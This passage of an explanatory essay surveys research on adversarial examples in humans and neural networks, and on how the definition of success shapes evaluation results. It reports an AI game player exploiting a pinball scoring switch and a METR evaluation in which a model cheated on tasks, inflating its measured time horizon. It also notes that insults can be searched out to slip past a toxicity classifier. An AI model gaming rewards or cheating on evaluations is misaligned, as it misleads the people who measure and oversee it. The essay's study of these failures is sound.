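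Firestone argues that a fair comparison puts people and machines under similar constraints. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a study in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small reduction lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points on average but machines' accuracy by only 14. The researchers concluded that people use features that the machines lack, but they had chosen the images according to where people failed. When other researchers used a machine to choose the crops, a neural network's accuracy dropped noticeably at the last step, while people's dropped only a little.

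Adversarial examples raise the same issue, because a person usually has plenty of time to look at an altered image and can give any answer. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made the conditions more equal. They added a step to several networks that imitated the blur of human vision, then designed alterations to fool all of those networks at once. They showed the images to people for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels. People made more mistakes on the altered images than on the originals. Turning the alteration upside down before adding it made it less effective, so lower image quality alone did not explain the mistakes.

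In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that look like static or abstract patterns but that networks confidently label as objects. Asked which label a machine had chosen, people picked the right one more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and ran new experiments. They found much weaker agreement, which depended on the images and answer options used, and no agreement for some kinds of image.

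*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with alterations too small to change what a picture appears to show. People saw two altered versions of a photograph and were asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even though neither looked like one. They chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance. This means that people are somewhat sensitive to the same patterns as networks, but not that they share the networks' mistakes, because a slight preference in a forced choice is very different from calling a vase a cat.

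The evidence therefore supports a partial overlap. People who work on AI safety still disagree about whether adversarial examples prove that a network has learned the wrong concept.

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives one argument that training finds a boundary that happens to fit the data, even when a short and exact rule is available. In its artificial problem, the inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to say which sphere a point is on. The correct rule is to measure the distance from the centre, which a person could work out from a handful of examples. After training on a million points, a network made no errors on 10 million new ones. But its boundary was a stretched ellipsoid that cut through the spheres in many directions, so it would misclassify some points on each sphere.

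The opposing argument is that the network did what it was trained to do when it used faint patterns that predict the label, such as those in the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. Critics reply that, if so, programs trained by playing against themselves should not have such weaknesses, but the Go programs did. This reply is not decisive, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach the positions another opponent would exploit.

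Researchers also disagree about whether better training can fix the problem. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to design new alterations. The total distance between an altered image and its original was at most 30, while two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. These alterations changed people's answers as well as the networks', while random changes of the same size did not affect people. The networks' boundaries had moved closer to people's. Sceptics object that adversarial training covers only the kinds of alteration the developer specifies, and that it needs correct labels for the altered inputs. People are slow to supply these labels and can be fooled too.

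Part of this dispute is about what "the wrong concept" means. If people agree on the correct label, one adversarial example proves that the network's rule differs from the intended one. It does not prove that the rule is useless, or that a better-trained network would have the same flaw. How much the difference matters depends on where the inputs come from. A toxicity classifier's mistakes on text nobody would write don't harm a forum where the classifier is only run on ordinary comments. They become serious if users look for insults that get past the classifier, or if another program generates thousands of comments and keeps those rated least toxic, because both will tend to find the inputs on which the classifier is wrong.

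### Deciding what counts as success

Whether a test result counts as a failure depends on the model's stated job. If the forum's policy is to remove every comment with a slur, even a quoted one, then flagging "He called me an idiot, so I reported him" may be correct, and the insulting-word rule is close to the intended one.

Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a similar case in a pinball video game. A neural network scored far more than people do, but its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, the levers that players use to hit the ball. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch and kept scoring. This is an excellent strategy for getting the highest score in that program, but it fails if the intended job is to play pinball, because a real machine would end the turn after a few hard nudges.

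The choice of what counts as success can greatly change a headline result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, it published a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider these figures robust, but only the definition of success differed between them, not the model's behaviour. A tester who decides beforehand whether the method matters, and who publishes the score under both definitions, lets readers see which job the model can do.
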